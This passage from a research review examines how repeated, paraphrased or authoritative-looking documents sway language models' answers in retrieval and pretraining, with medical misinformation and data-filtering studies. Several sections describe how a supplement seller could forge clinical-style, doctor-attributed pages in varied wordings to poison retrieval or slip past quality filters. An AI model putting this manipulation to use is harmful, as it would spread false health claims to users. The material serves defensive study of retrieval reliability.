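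Repetition usually mattered less when the prompt already contained a document on each side. Models then needed more documents to change their answers, and in Llama-3.1-70B the influence of different documents grew relative to that of paraphrases. Some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases than to different documents. Retrieving a dissenting document may therefore reduce, though not necessarily eliminate, the influence of a popular claim.

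Asking a model which document influenced its answer is unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model was right for 26% of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question.

### When no document disagrees

Repetition has much less effect when the documents contain no rival claim. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 1,900 questions about invented events. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different types, such as a news report, a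 blog post and an encyclopedia article, it answered 87.8% correctly.

The other models showed the same pattern, except that the smallest gained three or four points from paraphrases. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier study, CUE-R, in which duplicating a document also left accuracy unchanged.

These results are compatible with those on conflicting documents. A model that misreads the only document in its prompt will probably misread a copy of it too. When two documents disagree and the model finds both answers plausible, adding a copy of one document can lead the model to choose that document's answer.

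Ross and colleagues attribute the gain from varied documents to their diversity. But some types of document were much easier to use than others. Given a single document, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.6% of the time with an encyclopedia article and 61.9% with a social media post. Every set of five types included an encyclopedia article, so much of the gain may have come from one clear document rather than from agreement among several. Exact wording does not explain the whole gain, because varied documents still raised accuracy from 41.7% to 64.7% on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer in nearly the same words.

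Rewording a single document also made it slightly less useful to all four models. This might partly explain why paraphrases had a weaker effect at first in GroupQA, even though one paraphrase contains as much independent evidence as one original document.

### Copies from several outlets

News stories are a practical case, because many outlets reprint the same agency report. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language articles and found that 18.9% had near-copies at other outlets. They then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how many claims each model accepted as true.

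| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

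Copies from different outlets led the two smaller models to accept claims, and the note did not significantly change their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most claims after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, but the model accepted the claim every time when given three different wordings. A forger can easily reword a report, so different wording does not reliably show that reports are independent.

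Llama 3.2 3B accepted no claims when all three copies came from one outlet. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, the same model had favoured a table that one social media user posted twice. That task made the model choose between two rival facts, while the three-copy task let it reject the only claim on offer. The effect of repetition therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

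More copies did not always persuade the models more. Ten copies from different outlets lowered acceptance to 44% in Llama and 50% in phi4. Attributing the three copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News also lowered acceptance, from 90% to 55% in phi4 and from 76% to 50% in Gemini Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious.

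Gemini Pro overreacted to the note. Three reprints of one story provide about as much evidence as one report, so acceptance should have returned to roughly 64%, as in the first row, but it dropped to zero. The model also rejected every true claim about invented people when the note was present. When a note described three different wordings as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, so a false note could discredit accurate reporting.

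Removing copies before the model sees them avoids relying on its response to a note. In a simulated news stream, showing only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied false claims that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It reduced the share of true claims they accepted by an average of at most 4.2 points. But a detector that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written their own articles from a shared source.

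### Why counting each source once can be wrong

Reports from the same source can still add information, so treating every source as one vote is too simple. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems with exact answers. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and each report was 65% likely to be correct. The prompt stated how closely the errors of reports from the same source were related.

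Suppose a source's reports are each right 65% of the time, and a question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand. If three of the source's reports agree and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%. If two of the reports copy the third, the probability stays at 65%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones.

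Shao and colleagues told four recent commercial models to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 problems with independent errors, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Following the rule exactly gives a mean squared error of 0.044 on these problems, so both models must have been almost exactly right before they received the instruction.

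The same instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the extra reports were pure copies and made them worse when the reports' errors were independent. The best models can evidently weigh related reports correctly when they know how the reports are related. Search results rarely contain that information, so a model may not be able to tell whether three articles about a supplement draw on three trials or one press release.

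### False claims in medical records

Giving more weight to official-looking text can also lead a model to accept false claims that appear in it. In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study of how 20 models handled false medical claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false material overall, but almost 47% of it in hospital discharge notes and 9% in Reddit posts.

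Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes real notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation each. One recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical advice.

The gap between notes and Reddit posts overstates the effect of format, because the claims also differed. The social media set in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* consisted of 140 commonly circulated health rumours. Other websites may already have refuted many of these, while the false recommendations in the notes were new. The models also accepted few false claims in a third set of invented clinical cases, so a medical setting alone was not enough to make them accept false claims. A fair comparison would put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

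Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* provides better evidence by varying the wording around the same claims. Acceptance rose when the prompt attributed a claim to an experienced senior clinician, although this made little difference for claims from social media. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when models were told that many people supported the claim. Models may have learned to discount explicit appeals to popularity, even though repeated documents can still sway them.

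Larger models were generally less susceptible, and GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the false claims. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reprints a comment from the journal, reports that models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. The newest model named in these accounts is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

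### Signs of authority are easy to copy

In these experiments, a model's information about a document's source came from text in the prompt, so it could not check whether a registry had issued a table or a hospital had written a note. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives evidence, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Anyone who controls the text can therefore give a document extra weight by attributing it to an authoritative source.

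A supplement seller could write a product claim in the style of a clinical summary, attribute it to a senior doctor and publish differently worded versions on several websites. This would exploit both the preference for official-looking text and the effect of repetition. Telling a model to trust authoritative sources offers little protection if the model recognises them by their names and style. The software that retrieves a document has to establish where it came from and pass that information to the model separately from the document's text.

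## Does retrieval from trusted sources correct the answers?

Putting a trusted document in the prompt usually improves a model's answer, but models often use only part of its advice. Searching the open web adds another problem, because many of the results come from companies with something to sell.

### How popular claims enter a search

A retrieval system starts with a query, which may be the user's own question or a model's rewrite of it. The query's wording already favours some pages over others. "Saw palmetto benefits", for example, resembles the text of a product page more than that of a Cochrane review.

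The program then ranks passages by how well they match the query. One common method converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

similarity = (*q* · *d*)/(|*q*| |*d*|)

where *q* is the query's vector and *d* is the passage's. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It measures whether a passage is about the right subject, so a false claim can score as high as a true one.

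Frequency affects the results even if the ranking method gives popular claims no extra weight. Suppose 100 pages match the query equally well, sellers wrote 90 of them, and the program picks five at random. All five will come from sellers 58% of the time.

Copies make this worse by taking places that other passages could have had. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a redundancy ratio of about 3 among the top 15 results, so those results contain only about five different passages. Copies occur because different documents often contain identical text, indexes list the same passage under several labels, and systems that combine two search methods can retrieve it twice.

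Finally, the model reads the selected passages and writes an answer. Repeated passages can sway it, as they do when documents conflict. Its stored knowledge can also influence the answer, even when that knowledge conflicts with the passages.

### Reading a current guideline

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the reading stage separately in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to medical recommendations between successive editions of guidelines. Each of 14 models received the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, so none had to search. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognised the change, whether it was clinically correct and whether it fully used the new guidance.

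Suppose a guideline once recommended a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for those under 75 with healthy kidneys. An answer that mentions the age limit but not the kidney requirement reflects only part of the change.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully used the new guidance | Gap between recognition and full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |
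| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model tested. Training on medical text did not close the gap in MedGemma, and Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model had nearly the same gap as its 4-billion-parameter one.

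Most of these failures did not involve outdated advice. Qwen3-4B failed to use the new guidance fully in 41.5% of its answers, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new. Other common errors were leaving out a condition, getting the strength of a recommendation wrong or applying it to the wrong patients. Models were also less likely to use longer recommendations fully, as one would expect if they were dropping details. Even the outdated content may have come from the prompt, which included the old recommendation, rather than from stored knowledge.

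ChronoEvo is therefore good evidence that supplying the right document is not enough, but weak evidence that frequency overrides a document. Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and found that 144 did not fully use the new guidance and that 61 of those were clinically incorrect, so the omissions can matter to patients. This check was important because GPT-5 had also helped to build the benchmark. The clinicians were slightly stricter than GPT-5 about what counted as full use.

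### Stored knowledge against the document

In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) gave models real web documents that contradicted each other about a treatment. Each of the 920 cases pairs a correct document with an incorrect one, and together they cover 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The table shows how often four of the models answered correctly.

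| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Correct only | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Incorrect only | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% | 37.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o's error rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5% when it was given the correct document, so its stored knowledge rarely kept it from using good evidence. It also contradicted the incorrect document in most cases, even though its instructions were to answer from the document. Some resistance to documents is useful when the search returns bad ones.

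Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the correct document than with none. The documents averaged 2,347 words, and Augenstein reports that models use long documents less faithfully. Meditron3-8B, the same model further trained on medical text, did better with the correct document. But the correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so always answering "no" would have beaten Llama in every condition with a document.

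The order of the documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.4 points. A ranking error can therefore affect an answer even when the search finds the right page. The effect varied by model and almost disappeared in Meditron3-8B.

Frequently changing facts appear harder to correct with a document than facts that never change. Augenstein describes a 2024 study that gave models altered versions of both kinds. The result may be surprising, because the training text contains several versions of a changing fact, which should make the model less certain of any of them. How often a fact changed also predicted resistance to correction better than its popularity did, which does not fit a simple frequency explanation. If the finding extends to medicine, models may resist new guidelines more than corrections to settled facts.

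However, that study used artificial documents. In later work with real documents, Augenstein's group found that models rejected evidence less often than artificial tests had suggested, and that the evidence rarely conflicted directly with the models' stored knowledge. Models' rejection of evidence therefore probably explains fewer everyday errors than the artificial tests imply.

Retrieval can also replace a correct stored answer with a wrong one. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, put 100 TruthfulQA questions to GPT-4o, which answered 74 correctly without documents. It got 28 of those 74 wrong when the prompt contained three Wikipedia passages. Replacing one passage with a false one raised the number to 31, and replacing all three raised it to 42. A passage from a trusted site is little help if it does not answer the question,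 and Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages may have been incomplete or slightly off topic because a program chose them by matching words.

### What chatbots cite from the open web

When sellers write many of the pages on a subject, as with stem cell treatment, chatbots can end up linking to them often. According to SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links produced by 540 queries, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

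The share of links that led to sellers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. All six chatbots draw on the same web, so the number of clinic pages on it cannot by itself explain these differences. Their developers' choices about search and source selection probably matter more.

Of the links to businesses, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells to appear in related searches. They counted links but did not measure how many answers recommended the treatments, and a chatbot could cite a clinic while warning against it.

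Results were better for a broader set of questions. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) recorded 615 sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited for 100 common health questions. More than 75% came from established institutions, a category that included Wikipedia. The rest included every source without institutional backing, whereas the 24% for ChatGPT in the stem cell study were all treatment providers.

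In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google's Gemini writes above ordinary search results. They submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and compared the pages each summary cited with the top five ordinary results. The summaries cited only 44.4% of those results, although they cited 8.5 sources on average when they cited any.

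| Site | Share of ordinary results | Share of AI Overview citations |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Mayo Clinic | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Britain's National Health Service | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| WebMD | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Healthline | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The summaries relied somewhat more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. This may be partly because the summaries listed more sources, and pages further down the ranking may be more commercial. Differences on standard measures of page credibility were also small.

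A larger problem is that the cited pages often did not support the text. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that they supported 56.7% of checkable statements (95% interval: 45.3% to 68.6%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary's advice to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the cited pages.

Better-supported summaries were no more accurate. Summaries without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Gemini may write mainly from stored knowledge, or it may write first and look for matching pages afterwards. The retrieved pages could also be outdated or wrong. Agnoli and colleagues did not test Gemini without retrieval, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. If either of the first two is right, citing better pages would improve the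 list of sources without changing the answer.

### Changing which passages the model reads

The most direct remedy is to search only trusted sites. The program discards every passage whose web address is not on a list of these sites, then ranks the rest. In the example with 90 sellers, a list of only the ten independent sites would remove every sales page before ranking.

Retrieval from trusted sources can still return the wrong document. PubMed holds old reviews as well as new ones, and limiting retrieval to a list of trusted sites doesn't separate them. This may be one reason models still scored poorly when Vladika and colleagues added PubMed's top result to the prompt.

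Removing near-copies addresses repetition more directly. The program selects the best match first, then lowers the score of any passage that resembles one it has already selected. A common formula is

score = *λ* × relevance − (1 − *λ*) × highest similarity to a selected passage

With *λ* set to 0.7, an exact copy with a relevance of 0.90 scores 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33. A different passage with a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, so the program selects it instead. If the 90 sales pages were copies of only ten texts, removing the duplicates would leave ten sales pages and ten independent ones. The chance that five randomly chosen pages all came from sellers would fall from 58% to 1.6%.

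Removing copies also makes room for varied documents, which Ross and colleagues found more useful than repeated ones. Choosing passages as a group, as *OptiSet* (2026) does, reduces repetition too. On one collection of questions, *OptiSet* scored 84.3 for variety and an established ranking method scored 79.9, partly because *OptiSet* selected fewer passages. When both selected three passages, the scores were 80.6 and 79.2.

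Near-copies are a particular problem in guidelines, laws and financial reports, where many documents share most of their wording. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) reports that search methods that do well on standard tests often do poorly on such collections. Two editions of a guideline may differ only in a dose or an age limit, so a filter for near-copies could delete the new edition and keep the old one. The program should therefore identify editions of the same document and mark the latest one to keep before it removes near-copies.

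Ranking documents by the strength of their evidence is better than ranking them by date alone, since a shop can publish a new page every day. The procedure first keeps only the newest edition of each guideline or review. It then places current guidelines and reviews of good trials above single trials, and single trials above opinion, using dates only to break ties.

Labels such as publication date and study type are not enough to rank sources, as the reviews of saw palmetto show. The newer systematic review, which has more favourable results, would rank above Cochrane's 2023 review by date, and a program that looked only for the words "systematic review" would give both the same grade. A person or another model has to check the quality of the studies in each review.

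Zeng and colleagues ran the closest test of such priorities by instructing Qwen3-4B to prefer the updated guideline over conflicting older advice. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full use of the guideline hardly changed, at 59.3% compared with 58.5%. That small change is consistent with the pattern of errors, because telling a model to prefer new advice does not help when it leaves out half of that advice.

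### Scoring the reliability of each claim

A program can also estimate how believable each claim is. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, do this in several steps:

1. A language model breaks each document into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck – creation year – 1934".
2. A model acting as evaluator considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is true, then rates the fact's credibility from 0 to 10.
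3. The program combines credibility with relevance to the question and keeps the highest-scoring facts.
4. A model links these facts into chains, adding each chain to the next search query, until it has enough to answer.

The combined score is

*R* = *α* × relevance + (1 − *α*) × credibility

Jiang and colleagues found that an *α* of 0.4 worked best overall. In an invented example, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, a false claim has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2, and a true claim has a relevance of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.9. With this *α*, the false claim scores 0.48 and the true claim scores 0.82, so the true claim ranks higher.

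The researchers tested the method on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, after adding a false document for each question. In the ideal condition, they gave every Wikipedia document a score of 10 and every false document a 1. In the other condition, the evaluator estimated the scores. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions.

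| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Excluding low-scored documents, estimated scores | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, estimated scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

ReliableRAG did 10 to 16 points better with ideal scores than with estimated ones. The ideal results show how well it could work if someone had already identified the false documents, but identifying them is most of the problem. With estimated scores, excluding suspicious documents did almost as well as ReliableRAG on HotPotQA, though ReliableRAG had a clearer advantage on the other two sets. A version that gave the model the original documents instead of short facts did slightly better on HotPotQA with ideal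 scores, at 55.1%, but fell to 32.3% with estimated ones.

The evaluator could also reintroduce a bias toward frequent claims. Its ratings depend partly on what the underlying model has learned, so it may rate a popular myth as credible and its correction as doubtful. If the false claim above had a credibility of 0.8 and the true one 0.4, the myth would score higher, at 0.84 against 0.52. Jiang and colleagues used newly written falsehoods, which lack the advantage of being common, so their results may be too optimistic for conflict questions. Giving the evaluator each claim's source, date and type of study would reduce its reliance on stored knowledge.

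### The costs of a trusted pool

Retrieval can answer fewer questions when it is limited to trusted sources. Zeng and colleagues identified 1,266 revisions of whole guidelines but had usable text of both editions for only 379. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do, so some of the better sources may be missing before any filter applies. When the remaining sources contain no answer, the system must either say so or fall back on stored knowledge, which may reflect the majority view.

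Lists of trusted sites also go out of date. Agnoli and colleagues used a list of 476 organisations linked from MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site, as one sign of credible authorship. Someone has to update such a list as organisations merge, move their guidelines or let their web addresses lapse. Approved sites can also contain outdated pages, so the system needs a record of which documents have replaced others.

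People will disagree about which sources to trust. British and European guidelines differ on saw palmetto, for example, so the answer could depend on which guidelines a model can retrieve. Including both would let the model explain the disagreement, if it also had the date of each recommendation and the evidence behind it.

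## Can pretraining give authoritative sources more weight?

Retrieval doesn't change a model's stored knowledge, but a developer can do so by changing the pretraining text. Filtering removes documents the developer considers poor. Upweighting makes chosen documents count for more by repeating them or multiplying their effect on the loss. Labelling puts the source, such as a web address, at the start of each document.

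In theory, filtering or upweighting sources can reverse a majority in the training data, but repeating authoritative sources may not add enough weight to do so. Labels can make training more efficient, though they seem to help least with short, unlabeled questions, which is how most people ask. Researchers have mostly measured general test scores, loss or the number of facts a model can store, and very few have tested questions on which sources conflict.

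### How much weight reverses a majority

In the example of the invented remedy, 60 of the 80 formal documents say it fails and 20 say it works. Of the other 920, 40 say it fails and 880 say it works. If the developer gives each formal document a weight of *w*, the totals are

fails: 40 + 60*w*

works: 880 + 20*w*

These are equal when 40*w* = 840, so *w* = 21. At any higher weight, a model that matched the weighted frequencies would answer "fails" under greedy decoding. At *w* = 21, the formal documents would make up 65% of the text about the remedy, up from 8% originally.

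The required weight is the majority's lead outside the formal documents (880 − 40) divided by the authoritative answer's lead among them (60 − 20). Disagreement among the formal documents therefore raises the required weight. Without the 20 formal documents that say "works", a weight of 14 would be enough. If the formal documents had split 45 to 35, the weight would have to be 84, and if they had split evenly, no weight would work. No weight can raise the share for "fails" above 75%, its share among the formal documents.

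In medicine, some of this disagreement comes from superseded reviews. If the 20 dissenting documents were outdated, deleting them would reduce the required weight from 21 to 14 with almost no downside. Upweighting also cannot help when the whole trusted group is wrong, as in 2003, when it would have strengthened the case for saw palmetto.

The developer also has to choose one weight for a whole class of sources, such as medical journals, without knowing how sources split on each question. A weight of 21 would be too low for some questions and unnecessary for the many on which journals and the public agree.

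### How often a model can reread the same text

A model trained too many times on the same documents starts to memorise their wording and gets worse at predicting new text from the same source. Researchers call this overfitting. For years the usual guide was a 2023 finding, summarised in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), that about four passes over a dataset are as good as new data and further passes bring diminishing returns.

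That rule came from experiments that repeated the entire training text. A model tolerates more repetition when only one scarce source repeats and the rest of the text is new. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 models with up to 805 million weights trained on such mixtures, where the best number of passes through the scarce source reached 15 to 20. Two later studies found that fewer passes were best. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) repeated a fixed collection of 100 million tokens. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one to seven passes, with each extra pass replacing ordinary web text.

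| Study | Repeated text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | German web pages | up to 15–20 |
| Wang and Kanamori | Case law, 520 million weights | 12 |
| Wang and Kanamori | PubMed, 520 million weights | 8 |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | Mathematics | about 5 |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | Wikipedia, code and medical text | fewer than for mathematics |

The remedy needs a weight of 21, which is above every number in the table and far above those for medical text. The studies repeated different shares of the training text. In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, the scarce source supplied 80% of all tokens, while Sedova and colleagues got their best results with a much smaller share, 1.9% to 9.5% for their smallest German collection. A small set of guidelines in a huge web corpus is more like the second case, so the higher limit may be more relevant.

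The results for larger models are less clear. With a fixed amount of training text, bigger models overfit sooner. The best number of passes over PubMed fell from 11 in a model with 200 million weights to 8 in one with 520 million. But when Li, Gu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, as developers usually do, the best number rose slightly.

*Repetition Mismatch* points out that small trials can mislead for a related reason. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of guidelines and decides to make them 10% of the training text. With that mix, the model reads each guideline once in a trial of 10 billion tokens, but 100 times in a full run of 1 trillion.

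Sedova and colleagues use a formula for the declining value of repetition. If a model reads a source *r* times, the passes are worth

1 + *r*₁(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))

passes over new text, where *r*₁ is a constant fitted to the data. With an invented *r*₁ of 15, 21 passes would be worth about 12, and no number of passes could be worth more than 16. If influence on the answer followed the same curve, repetition alone would never reverse the majority in the example. Very heavy repetition may do worse than level off. In the experiments of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss eventually started to rise.

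However, all of these studies measured how well a model predicts new text from the repeated source. A developer might accept slightly worse predictions of medical prose in return for better answers about medicine. Slocum and colleagues provide the closest evidence on claims. Their models still adopted plausible claims from heavily repeated documents but became less likely to adopt an implausible one. The correction of a popular myth may be implausible to a model that has already learned the myth.

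A developer can reach the same ratio with less repetition by combining methods. Discarding two-thirds of the informal documents at random would reduce the required weight from 21 to 7. Paraphrasing the trusted documents would add variety but could introduce errors. Multiplying the trusted documents' effect on the loss avoids extra passes, but the model still trains on the same wording, so a similar limit may apply.

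A developer could also trust more documents. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of web pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, with repeating a larger set from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the larger set gave a lower loss (2.33 versus 2.80). But when authoritative and popular sources disagree, a wider definition of quality can admit more documents that support the popular view. If the developer also trusts 40 of the informal documents, of which 15 say the remedy fails and 25 say it works, the required weight rises from 21 to about 28.

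### What quality filters select

In the example, a developer could also produce a tie by keeping all the formal documents and only one in 21 of the others. Some real filters are at least that strict. In an experiment in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), the widely used DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1% of the raw web text. But the result depends on which documents the filter keeps. Keeping the 80 formal documents and a random tenth of the rest would leave 64 that say "fails" and 108 that say "works".

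Many developers choose documents with a classifier. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the ratings so that it could score the whole web with less compute. The developer then keeps pages above a threshold, often 3. Developers can also use scores to upweight documents. To imitate realistic training mixtures, *InfoLaw* (2026) sorts documents into five groups by their average score from two classifiers, drops the lowest group and gives the better groups a larger share, repeating documents if necessary.

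These scores depend on style as well as content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, about 5% to 7% of the pages moved from below the threshold to above it. The rewriting may have changed some of the content, so these figures are approximate. A supplement seller could rewrite a sales page the same way to get it past the filter.

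The original ratings are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose 100 pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting and asked students to rate them by the same criteria. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the large model's.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that quality classifiers help mainly by discarding the worst text. The text they keep does not closely resemble the high-quality examples they were trained on, and the classifiers can pick up irrelevant features such as document length. Such a filter may reliably remove spam but still be poor at distinguishing a Cochrane review from a well-written article that contradicts it.

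Filters can also remove knowledge that few people write about. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores some subjects, such as science, much higher than others, so a strict threshold leaves less text on the low-scoring subjects, whether or not that text is accurate. Rare facts are the most likely to disappear. If a filter keeps 2% of pages regardless of content, a fact that appears on 30 pages has a 55% chance of being lost entirely, while a fact on 3,000 pages would still appear on about 60. Language filters have a similar effect on knowledge recorded mainly in other languages. In Mohri and colleagues' experiment, an English filter alone removed 72% of the raw text.

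Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering is worthwhile at all. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did better with the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

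These results are evidence against filtering as a way to lower loss, but they don't show whether filtering makes a model repeat fewer myths. The researchers measured loss on three other text collections. A model can lower its loss on web text by imitating the text's mistakes more closely, so an unfiltered model could have a lower loss and repeat more myths. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text resembling high-quality text could do harm, but report finding little of it in Common Crawl.

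### How labels can protect useful facts

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge sources, points out that models normally train on documents without information about their origin. The models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Labeling each document with its source gives them this information directly.

The clearest benefit appeared in an artificial experiment. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of information each model stored per weight. They then replaced seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, who each appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them.

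When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk reduced its capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful document cut the loss to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures, capacity matched that of 100 exposures without junk. Without being told what the token meant, the model learned to prioritize text that began with it, where facts recurred. This resembles implicit meta-learning, in which a source's record affects how much a model learns from it later.

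But the junk did not contradict the useful facts, because it described different people. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead used junk made of many variations on only 1,000 people, it did no harm. A popular myth is more like this second kind of junk. It takes up little capacity because the model has to learn it only once, but it is harmful because it competes with the guideline's advice as an answer to the same question. The experiment therefore shows that labels can help a model retain rare facts, which matters if the guideline's advice would otherwise be lost, but not that they help it choose the guideline over the myth.

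### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on real web text. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model has to predict only the text after the name. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model learns to work without them. A model that had always seen labels did much worse when they were missing.

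MeCo improved average scores in models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. In a model with 1.6 billion weights trained on 160 billion tokens, it raised the average score on ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%, which equalled ordinary training on 240 billion tokens. Scrambled site names also worked, so the improvement did not require names that signal a site's reputation. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

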